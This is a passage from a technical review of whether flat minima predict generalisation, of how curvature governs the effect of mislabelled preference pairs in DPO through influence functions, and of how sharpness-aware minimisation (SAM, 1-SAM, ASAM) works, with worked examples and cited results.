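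The averages combine very different results. The scaled sharpness measure had an average τ of 0.762 among networks that differed only in learning rate, but 0.148 among networks that differed only in dropout. The unscaled sharpness bound had an average τ of −0.359 among the networks that differed only in dropout.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued against judging measures by their average performance, because a measure that explains generalisation should work everywhere. They ran 1.6 million ranking evaluations on 24 measures derived from the earlier ones. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental environment, although some worked in 90% of environments on SVHN, a set of house-number images.

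Both studies used small convolutional image classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest. Their results made sharpness look worth pursuing, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, which makes low sharpness a training objective.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection, that one can change a network's sharpness without changing anything it computes. Consider a network with one hidden unit:

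f(x) = w₂ × max(0, w₁x)

If one multiplies w₁ by a positive number and divides w₂ by the same number, the output stays the same for every input. Now take a single training example with x = 1 and target 1, and the loss ½(f(1) − 1)². Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit it exactly. At such a point the Hessian is

[ w₂²  1 ]
[ 1  w₁² ]

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The larger eigenvalue is 2 when w₁ = w₂ = 1, and 100.01 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The second solution is about fifty times as sharp, but both networks compute max(0, x), so they will make identical errors on any test set.

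The same trick works in deeper networks with this kind of hidden unit. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, they can make many eigenvalues large at once, so using more of the Hessian than its largest eigenvalue doesn't solve the problem. The 1997 definition fails too, because it places every minimum of such a network in a region of infinite volume, so all of them count as equally flat.

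Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar symmetries. In an attention layer, one can multiply the query weights by a constant and divide the key weights by it without changing the output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. One can rescale these two matrices in the same way.

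The rescaling argument means that a raw sharpness figure has no meaning until one fixes how the model is parameterised. But it doesn't show that ordinary training ends up at such lopsided solutions, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, in the experiments of the time, minima that generalised well did tend to be flatter. Rescaling also cannot reduce the sharpness in the example to less than 2. One could therefore still claim that the flattest solutions always generalise well, even though some sharp ones do too.

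### Adjusting sharpness for scale

The standard reply is to measure perturbations relative to the weights. In 2021 Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which allows large parameters to move further than small ones. In its worst-case form it is

the largest rise in loss over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where the division is element by element. Near a minimum, this replaces each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ with Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example above, all four entries become 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, showed that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by the main rescalings in transformers.

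Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any prediction. DPO's logistic loss behaves the same way once every training margin is positive. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured sharpness both with and without normalising the output scores.

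They tested two hypotheses and found support for neither. The strong one is that sharpness correlates closely with test error. The weak one is that the flattest models generalise well, regardless of how well sharper models do.

Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness also did not predict which of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, did best on ordinary ImageNet images. Nearly all of these versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On altered images, such as sketches, the flatter versions were consistently worse.

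The language experiment used BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text but does not write it. It compared 50 copies fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task, with only the random seed differing. All 50 did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates on one set of tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. Despite this wide variation, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

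Perhaps these models were too large, or too far from a true minimum, for the theory to apply. To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. They tried twelve definitions of sharpness. For convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (artificial variation of the training images), sharpness and test error correlated strongly. When they pooled all the groups, the correlation dropped to 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores. For transformers it was −0.68 without normalisation.

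Sharpness reflected the learning rate, since higher rates led to flatter solutions. A high learning rate often helps convolutional networks trained from scratch to generalise, so flatter solutions seem to generalise better. But fine-tuning CLIP at a high learning rate overwrites features that work well on unusual images, which makes flatness seem harmful.

They also analysed a model simple enough to solve by hand, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where u and v are the trained weights. With a suitable adjustment for scale, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A small sum favours solutions that use few inputs, which suits data where only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum favours solutions that spread the weight evenly, which suits data where most inputs matter. No single definition of sharpness can therefore suit every data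 set.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models trained on the same examples, because different training data produce a different loss surface. They therefore did not examine whether sharpness captures robustness to noisy labels.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularised models, including those trained with SAM, often sit in sharper minima than unregularised ones while generalising as well or better. In synthetic tasks, learning a tighter boundary between two classes raised sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly, so some functions may need a sharper minimum than others.

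### Flat solutions that only memorise

The claim that the flattest solutions always generalise is easier to test in a small network where one can calculate the minimum possible sharpness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested it this way on networks with one hidden layer. Each input was a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct label was the product of the first two. The experiments used 30 numbers per input, 100 training examples and 1-SAM, a version of SAM that computes a separate perturbation for each example. They measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian.

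| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did 1-SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Bias terms are constants added to the input of each hidden unit, and the two kinds of normalisation rescale the hidden units' outputs. The guarantee for batch normalisation holds only for training sets with a special structure, though 1-SAM also generalised without that structure.

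The network with bias terms shows what can go wrong. It can give each training example its own hidden unit, which responds to that example and to nothing else. Such a network fits the training set perfectly and outputs zero for every other input, so it has learned nothing about the rule. Yet it is as flat as any perfect fit can be. For squared-error loss and a perfect fit, Wen and colleagues showed that

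trace of the Hessian = (2/n) × Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the Jacobian, the derivative of the model's output on example i with respect to its parameters. With bias terms, each ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is at least 2|yᵢ|√(‖xᵢ‖² + 1). This limit depends only on the example. With 30 inputs and labels of ±1, the smallest possible trace is 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorising network reaches it, and so does a network with four active hidden units that computes the correct rule everywhere. Minimising the trace gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

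In the experiment, 1-SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse. Its test performance began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, 1-SAM generalised almost perfectly. Equally flat solutions that memorise the data also exist in that setting, so something other than low sharpness must have led 1-SAM to the right one.

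These are toy networks without wrong labels, so we can't infer from them how often a large model would find a flat solution that generalises poorly. But they rule out a general theorem that the flattest solution generalises well. Wen and colleagues extended the results to a logistic loss with label smoothing, the form that cDPO uses.

### Evidence from language models

The best evidence that flatness predicts good generalisation in language models comes from pre-training. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used training text from artificial sources, such as a random grammar, for which the lowest achievable loss was known. Liu and colleagues trained models to roughly that loss and then adapted them to other tasks. Models with nearly the same loss performed differently on those tasks. Accuracy kept improving when training continued after the loss had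 stopped falling, larger models beat smaller ones, and ordinary training beat training with an extra objective designed to make transfer worse. In all three comparisons, models with a smaller Hessian trace did better.

They also proved, for an artificial language of nested brackets, that among the models with the lowest loss, the flattest learns the most useful features. The result applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, which took too much compute to reach on real text. In every comparison, the models differed in training time, size or objective as well as in flatness.

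Fine-tuning received less attention, and *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that hardly anyone had examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the outcome of fine-tuning from a short trial run, uses flatness as one of its signals. It adds random noise to the parameters and records the average rise in loss. The paper reports that this measure separates data sets on which models generalise from those on which they overfit. Data sets differ in many ways, though, so a measure that predicts generalisation across them may not explain why one solution generalises better than another on the same data.

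The most detailed measurements so far are in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on example answers for four commercial tasks, in 224 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Some runs used LoRA and others trained all the parameters. They measured flatness with the Fisher trace, the average squared length of the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. It equals the Hessian trace at a well-fitted minimum and takes much less computation. A language-model judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

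O'Neill and colleagues first measured nine models before fine-tuning. Flatter models scored better, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between the trace and the judge's score. But larger models were both flatter and higher-scoring, and once they accounted for size, the correlation shrank to about −0.15.

O'Neill and colleagues sorted the fine-tuned models into four groups, each with the same base model, task and fine-tuning method, and compared runs within each group. Lower validation loss went with higher scores in all four, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace correlated more weakly with scores in every group, and for fully fine-tuned Llama the correlation had the opposite sign to the one the flatness hypothesis predicts. They had said in advance that they would reject the hypothesis if the trace did not help predict scores among runs with the same loss, and they concluded that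 it did not reliably help.

Some evidence does link flatter minima to better generalisation. Among pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01, the flatter run scored higher in 57 to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The top figure is 17 of 22 pairs, with a reported p-value of about 0.008. That corresponds to a one-sided test on the strongest of four groups, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

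Flatness was more clearly linked to what the models retained. O'Neill and colleagues measured general instruction-following with the IFEval benchmark. Across runs with different numbers of passes through the data, sharper models did better on the task they were trained for (a correlation of 0.34) and slightly worse on IFEval (−0.19 at equal loss). The researchers also compared two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. Muon gave flatter models with higher IFEval scores on all four tasks, and the correlation between the trace and IFEval was −0.71. That correlation comes from only eight models and falls just short of significance at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.74 in a two-sided test. Muon may also preserve general ability for reasons unrelated to flatness.

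None of this work used preference pairs. O'Neill and colleagues also used data that had passed an automatic evaluation, which they describe as free of label noise. Their results are therefore good evidence that flatness poorly predicts the quality of ordinary fine-tuning, but only weak evidence about what happens when some labels are wrong.

### From correlation to cause

Jiang and colleagues point out that flatness and generalisation can be correlated for two reasons. A training setting might reduce sharpness, which then improves generalisation, or it might improve generalisation directly and reduce sharpness as a side effect. In the second case, flattening the solution by some other means would not improve generalisation. Learning rate, model size and choice of optimiser could all work in this second way.

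Comparing models trained with the same settings rules out some of these alternatives. The BERT experiment, where only the random seed differed, is the cleanest comparison here, and it found almost no correlation between sharpness and generalisation. This doesn't prove that flatness has no effect, because random seeds may produce too little variation in sharpness to matter. A side effect can also hide a benefit of flatness. If a high learning rate flattens a solution but also damages useful features, the damage may outweigh the benefit.

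In the rescaling example, only sharpness changes and test error stays exactly the same, so the raw sharpness of a finished model cannot by itself make it generalise well or badly. Any causal claim has to be about a measure that rescaling doesn't change, or about how searching for flat regions changes the function that training finds.

Training with SAM is closer to an experiment, because SAM is designed to find flatter solutions. But it also changes the whole course of training, and the layer-normalisation result shows that it can improve generalisation for reasons that sharpness doesn't capture. A more convincing test would reduce sharpness in several unrelated ways, at equal training loss, and check whether the benefit is similar each time. To answer the question about wrong labels, the test would also have to flip some labels and measure how much the model changes.

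## How curvature governs the effect of one wrong label

A flat minimum tolerates a shift in the parameters, but it can worsen the effect of a wrong label, because a wrong label changes the gradient. The usual argument for flat minima, that they tolerate noise in the training data, therefore may not hold for wrong labels.

### Fixed distance and fixed force

The one-parameter loss ½h(θ − a)² is flatter when h = 1 than when h = 10. If noise moves θ 0.1 away from the minimum, the loss rises by 0.005 in the flat case and by 0.05 in the sharp one. Sharpness measures how much this kind of disturbance raises the loss, and the PAC-Bayes argument relies on the same kind of disturbance.

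Now suppose the noise adds a constant 0.1 to the gradient. Training settles where h(θ − a) + 0.1 = 0, so θ moves by 0.1/h, which is 0.1 in the flat basin and 0.01 in the sharp one. The original loss rises by 0.1²/(2h), or 0.005 in the flat basin and 0.0005 in the sharp one, so both the shift in θ and the rise in loss are ten times larger in the flat basin.

### The push from one flipped pair

Let Δ be the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the DPO loss, so that the margin is m = βΔ and the pair's loss is ℓ(m). Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, reversing the label adds βΔ to the pair's loss and exactly β∇Δ to its gradient, whatever the margin. The gradient weights for the right and wrong labels change with the margin, from 0.119 and 0.881 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 and 0.993 at 5, but they always add up to 1.

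Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate how far such a force moves a trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning to predict the effect of removing or altering a training example without retraining. At a minimum, the gradients of all n pairs average to zero. Flipping one label adds (β/n)∇Δ to that average. Moving the parameters by a small step δ changes the average gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the whole training loss. The two changes cancel when

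δ ≈ −(β/n) H⁻¹ ∇Δ

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In a sharp direction, moving the parameters would greatly increase the loss on many other pairs, so one wrong label shifts the parameters only slightly. It shifts them further in a flat direction, where the loss would increase less.

A large move in the parameters is harmless, though, if it leaves the model's preferences alone. For a new pair with gradient ∇Δ′, the margin changes by about

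−(β²/n) ∇Δ′ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Δ

A flat solution can still resist wrong labels if its flat directions are ones along which the margins hardly change.

The estimate works well when its assumptions hold. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026) tested it on DPO with a 20-parameter log-linear model, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. They added single "ties", pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, and retrained the model each time. The predicted change in the model's reliance on those features had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign in 99.8% of cases. Adding a tie differs from flipping a label, but both calculations use H⁻¹ in the same way.

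### What makes the DPO loss curved

For one pair, differentiating the DPO loss twice gives

β² σ(m)σ(−m) ∇Δ∇Δᵀ − β σ(−m) ∇²Δ

and H is the average of this over all pairs, plus the curvature of any penalty.

The outer-product term, β²σ(m)σ(−m)∇Δ∇Δᵀ, is never negative. It combines the Jacobian ∇Δ with a weight, σ(m)σ(−m), that measures how quickly the pair's pull changes with its margin. The weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. This term supplies the resistance to a wrong label, because a correctly labelled pair pulls back harder when the wrong label lowers its margin. A pair with a margin of 5 hardly reacts to a small change in that margin.

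The other term contains ∇²Δ, which describes how the Jacobian changes with the parameters. It can have either sign. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it is zero for a log-linear model, because the normalising terms of two responses to the same prompt cancel. A language model normalises its probabilities token by token, and those terms generally don't cancel between two different texts.

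The weights on both terms shrink on well-fitted pairs, but they diverge on pairs with negative margins, such as wrong labels that the model has not memorised. At a margin of −5, the outer-product weight is 0.007, while the weight on the other term, σ(−m), is 0.993. Such a pair adds almost no curvature that reliably limits the effect of other wrong labels, and its total contribution to the curvature may be negative.

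Negative curvature occurs in practice. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimated Hessian eigenvalues for the output layer of DPO-trained models and found values as high as 149.6 and as low as −143.1. The outer-product term cannot produce a negative eigenvalue, so the ∇²Δ term must be large for that layer. These figures are averages over training batches, and a single batch tends to have more extreme eigenvalues than the full data set, so the true range is probably narrower. But if the full Hessian has any negative eigenvalues, the model is not at a minimum and the influence formula does not apply without changes.

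### Two ways to become flat

A model with one parameter shows why lower curvature can either raise or lower sensitivity to a wrong label. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose every margin changes at the same rate J as the parameter moves, so J is the size of the Jacobian (with β included). Ignore the ∇²Δ term, give every pair the same weight w = σ(m)σ(−m), and add a penalty ½λθ². The curvature is then wJ² + λ. One flipped label exerts a force of J/n, which moves the parameter by J/(n(wJ² + λ)). Multiplying by J again gives the size of the change in the margin:

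margin shift = (1/n) × J² / (wJ² + λ)

The table starts from n = 100, w = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and J = 1 and then changes one quantity at a time.

| Setting | Curvature | Parameter shift | Margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Halve the Jacobian (J = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Raise the margins (w = 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Halving the Jacobian and raising the margins flatten the solution by a similar amount, but the first cuts the effect of the wrong label by 60% and the second increases it by about 80%. Lower sharpness alone therefore cannot show whether a model has become less sensitive to wrong labels. That also depends on how the model became flatter, which is why SAM's effect on the Jacobian matters.

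A smaller Jacobian reduces the margin shift only if something, here the penalty, holds the parameters back. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the shift is 1/(nw) for every J, because a smaller Jacobian weakens the wrong label's pull and the other pairs' resistance equally. Changing J then only changes the units of θ, so the rescaling objection applies in full. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.001, halving J only lowers the shift from 0.099 to 0.096.

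With squared-error loss, w is constant, so a model that fits its data perfectly can become flatter only if its Jacobian shrinks. The trace formula from Wen and colleagues is for this setting. With logistic loss, a model can also become flatter by increasing its margins, which it can do by becoming more confident without learning anything new.

There is good evidence for this second route in classifiers. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) trained logistic regression on MNIST (handwritten digits) with three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Between no weight decay and the highest level, the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 15.84 and validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.08%. The flattest model was therefore the least accurate. The loss is convex, so these runs could not have ended in different basins. Weight decay kept the weights small, which limits how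 confident the model can become and keeps the curvature from fading. Granziol did not study wrong labels here, but in the one-parameter model, weight decay should reduce sensitivity to them by raising both w and λ.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that in DPO, the Hessian approaches zero as margins grow, and training may stall. It is less clear how much the loss flattens in an ordinary run. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded an average w of 0.250 over the first 83 steps of a DPO run and 0.237 over the later steps. A w of 0.237 corresponds to a margin of about 0.5, whereas w falls to 0.1 at a margin of about 2.1 and to 0.01 at about 4.6. For the typical pair in this run, the loss had barely started to flatten, though some pairs may have had much larger margins.

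The Jacobian may have changed more. In the same run, the average length of the gradient tripled, from 29.9 to 90.3, even though the weight σ(−m) tends to fall as margins grow. Most likely, the individual ∇Δ vectors became longer or pointed in more similar directions. If so, curvature may have risen while w fell.

### From one wrong label to two noisy data sets

The same calculation roughly estimates how much the margins would differ between two teams that train on 10,000 pairs, each with a different random 2,000 wrong labels. In a direction where correct labels push the parameter up and down equally often, most of the wrong labels' pushes cancel. The remaining net push has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.8), or 40 times the push of one label. At the starting values in the table, the two teams' margins would typically differ by about 0.028. Halving the Jacobian reduces this difference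 to 0.011, and lowering w to 0.01 raises it to 0.051.

The result of this calculation depends on both the curvature and the strength of the noise in each direction. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) similarly criticises flatness as a predictor of generalisation, because the Hessian does not capture the variation in the data.

### Where the estimate breaks down

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex around it. DPO often meets neither condition. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, for example, trained its models for a single pass through the data. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) cites uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one reason influence estimates are hard to compute for large language models.

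Short training changes the one-parameter model less than one might expect. If training lasts for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) and there is no penalty, the margin shift is

(1 − e^(−wJ²t)) / (nw)

For t = 10, this gives 0.063 at the starting values, 0.022 with half the Jacobian and 0.095 with w = 0.01. The order is the same as before because early stopping limits how far the parameters move, much as a penalty does. In very short runs the shift is close to J²t/n, which depends on the Jacobian but not on w. These formulas treat w and J as constant, but in DPO every pair starts at w = 0.25 and both quantities change during training.

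The evidence on influence functions in real networks is mixed. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network that had not converged. They made the Hessian invertible by adding damping, a constant on its diagonal that works like the penalty λ. Predicted and actual changes in test loss correlated at 0.86 across the 100 most influential training examples. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found fairly accurate estimates in shallow networks but frequent errors in deep and wide ones.

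Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the disagreement. They deleted random training examples from five networks trained on MNIST and compared the estimates with three kinds of retraining:

| What happens after the deletion | Correlation with the influence estimate |
|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | −0.55 to 0.45 |
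| Continue from the trained parameters | −0.28 to 0.51 |
| Continue, with a penalty for moving the parameters or changing other predictions | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The estimates therefore describe a local adjustment to a trained model better than a fresh training run, which they describe badly, and the two-teams question is about fresh runs. DPO runs start from the same reference model, which should remove some of the differences that random initialisation causes, but none of these tests used DPO.

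The approximations are cruder in language models. Moya and colleagues estimated the curvature of a one-billion-parameter model from 1,000 pairs, dropped the ∇²Δ term and added damping equal to 5% of the largest eigenvalue. Choosing ties by estimated influence worked better than choosing them at random. But ranking ties by margin size, without any curvature estimate, worked about as well on one task and better on the other, so the result is little evidence that the curvature estimate was accurate.

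Influence scores can still help find suspicious labels, because this only requires a rough ranking. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), annotators who could not see the original labels re-examined pairs from Anthropic's HH data. The 100 pairs with the most harmful estimated influence contained significantly more wrong labels than 100 random pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also reports promising results for filtering noisy pairs, but only on one small data set. A simpler score that compared gradients and ignored curvature was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

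Finally, the formula describes one or a few flips, but real data sets may contain thousands. With many labels and no penalty, the earlier pair with p = 0.9 starts at its ideal margin of 2.20, where w is 0.09. Reversing 1% of the labels, all from A to B, lowers the margin by 0.107, close to the influence estimate of 0.111. Random flips at a rate of 20% lower the margin by 1.15, but the estimate is 1.78, over 50% higher. The gap arises because w rises to 0.19 as the margin falls, so the remaining correct labels counteract the flips more strongly than they did at the start.

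## How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) differs from ordinary training only in where it computes the gradient. At each step, it moves the parameters a short way uphill on the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Lower curvature can come from a smaller Jacobian or merely from larger margins, and these have opposite effects on sensitivity to a wrong label. SAM's effect on that sensitivity therefore depends on exactly what the uphill move adds to the gradient.

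### The objective and the update

Ordinary training minimises the loss L(w) at the current parameters w. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret and colleagues instead minimise the worst loss nearby:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a perturbation of the parameters and ρ is the perturbation radius. The worst nearby loss equals L(w) plus the largest rise within the radius, so the objective penalises both high loss and sharpness. A PAC-Bayes bound motivates this objective. Under the bound, the test loss is at most the worst nearby loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Foret and colleagues replaced that term with ordinary weight decay because the term's exact form depends on details of the proof.

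Finding the true worst point would take a separate optimisation at every training step. SAM uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) on the current batch.
2. Treat the loss near w as a straight slope, so that L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·g. The worst step of length ρ then points directly uphill, which gives ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute a second gradient on the same batch at the perturbed point, ∇L(w + ε̂).
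4. Go back to w and update it with the second gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂), where η is the learning rate.

In the last step, any standard optimiser, such as AdamW, can take the second gradient in place of the ordinary one.

The perturbation ε̂ depends on w, so the exact derivative of L(w + ε̂) includes a term for how ε̂ changes with w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and found to their surprise that including it made results worse in an initial experiment. The term would be zero if ε̂ were the true worst point on the sphere, because the gradient there is parallel to ε̂ and any small change to ε̂ that keeps its length fixed is perpendicular to ε̂.

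### What the second gradient adds

For a small radius, one can expand the second gradient around w:

∇L(w + ε̂) ≈ ∇L + ρH∇L/‖∇L‖

The extra term multiplies the direction of the gradient by the Hessian H, so it strengthens the gradient most where the curvature is high. It is also the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖, so to first order SAM minimises L + ρ‖∇L‖, the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient.

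For example, the loss L = ½(10x² + y²) is ten times as curved along x as along y. At the point (1, 1), the gradient is (10, 1), with length 10.05. With ρ = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.0995, 0.00995), and the gradient at the perturbed point is (10.995, 1.010). The steep component has grown by about 10% and the shallow one by about 1%. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent moves to (0.500, 0.950) and SAM to (0.450, 0.9495).

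This bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM can't find a flatter part of it. The two methods differ more near the bottom. The perturbation always has length ρ, however small the gradient gets, so SAM's gradient doesn't fade as the parameters approach a minimum. For a one-parameter bowl ½hθ², ordinary gradient descent settles at zero, while SAM ends up jumping back and forth between

θ = ±ηhρ/(2 − ηh)

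With the same η and ρ, the oscillation is ±0.033 for h = 10 but only ±0.0026 for h = 1. A real loss surface has long valleys whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Repeated jumps from wall to wall can push the parameters along the valley towards a wider part.

The penalty ρ‖∇L‖ alone would not explain such a drift, because it is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, attributed the effect to the gradient aligning with the Hessian's top eigenvector during SAM training, which is consistent with jumps across the steepest direction. They also distinguished three notions of sharpness: the one SAM is meant to penalise, the easier-to-compute one in the algorithm, and the one in the generalisation bound. When gradients are computed on the full data set, each of the two approximations in SAM's derivation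 is misleading on its own, but together they predict the right effect. They proved that SAM with random batches reduces the sharpness in the generalisation bound.

In image classifiers, SAM lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the usual measure of sharpness. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that this eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that SAM often raised other measures, including the Fisher-Rao norm and SAM-sharpness. SAM therefore finds flatter minima only by some definitions of flatness.

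### One perturbation or many

The steps above use one perturbation for the whole batch. One can also split the batch into groups, compute a separate perturbation for each group and average the resulting gradients. At the extreme, 1-SAM gives every example its own perturbation. With ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, a batch of n examples gives the update direction

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w + ε̂ᵢ), where ε̂ᵢ = ρ∇ℓᵢ/‖∇ℓᵢ‖

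Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The large first components cancel, so the average is (0, 1) and a shared perturbation moves only the second parameter. 1-SAM perturbs the parameters separately for each example, along that example's own gradient, so it mostly moves the first parameter. A shared perturbation penalises the length of the average gradient, which is 1 here, while 1-SAM penalises the average length of the gradients, which is √10, or about 3.16. The two penalties differ most when gradients oppose each other, as they do for a right and a wrong label on similar preference pairs.

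The batch size changes what SAM flattens. According to the theory summarised by Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, SAM on the full data set controls the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while SAM with a single example per batch is thought to lower its trace.

When Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, sharing each perturbation among fewer examples tended to improve generalisation. In their larger runs, each accelerator (the chip that processes one share of the batch) computed its own perturbation, and they advise against synchronising these across accelerators. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that a single perturbation for the whole batch brings no gain over ordinary training unless the batch is small. Two experiments labelled "SAM", with the same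 radius and batch size, may therefore use different methods if one spreads its batches over more chips.

### Making the radius relative: ASAM

SAM's fixed radius has the same rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised for sharpness, so SAM can treat two sets of weights very differently even when they compute the same function. For example, suppose the network is f(x) = w₂ × max(0, w₁x), with the input x = 1 and the target 0.9. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same function, with an output of 1. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's perturbation raises the output to 1.15 in the first case and to 2.00 in the second.

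Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, built their adaptive sharpness into SAM. If T is the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the constraint on the perturbation becomes ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, and the worst step on a straight slope is

ε̂ = ρT²g/‖Tg‖

In the example, this raises each weight in both copies by 7.1%, so both outputs rise to 1.15. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to T so that weights near zero can still move.

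They justified the change partly by showing that adaptive sharpness correlated better with the generalisation gap. Across image classifiers trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, Kendall's τ was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. Among networks that differed only in dropout, however, the adaptive version did worse (−0.092 against 0.102). Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested larger models and found no dependable correlation. The stronger argument for ASAM is that its perturbation doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

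### What SAM costs

SAM needs two forward and backward passes per step, and the second can't start until the first has finished. It also has to store the perturbation or a second copy of the weights, which takes 16 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. 1-SAM is even harder to run efficiently because each example needs its own perturbed copy of the model, so a simple implementation has to process the examples one by one.

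A fair comparison should therefore give ordinary training more time. Foret and colleagues also trained their baselines for twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of the normal and doubled runs. SAM still produced lower test errors. On CIFAR-10, for example, it lowered the best test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%, and the gains were much larger when some of the training labels had been randomly changed. Studies of language models have mostly compared equal numbers of steps, which favours SAM.

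### Fine-tuning with SAM

The first substantial language-model results came from Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*. They fine-tuned four sizes of T5, a model that turns one text into another, on standard language-understanding tasks. To save time, they computed the perturbation from a quarter of each batch, which made training about 25% slower instead of 100%. These are their overall scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight such tasks:

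| Model size | Ordinary, all data | SAM, all data | Ordinary, 5% of data | SAM, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 77.0 |

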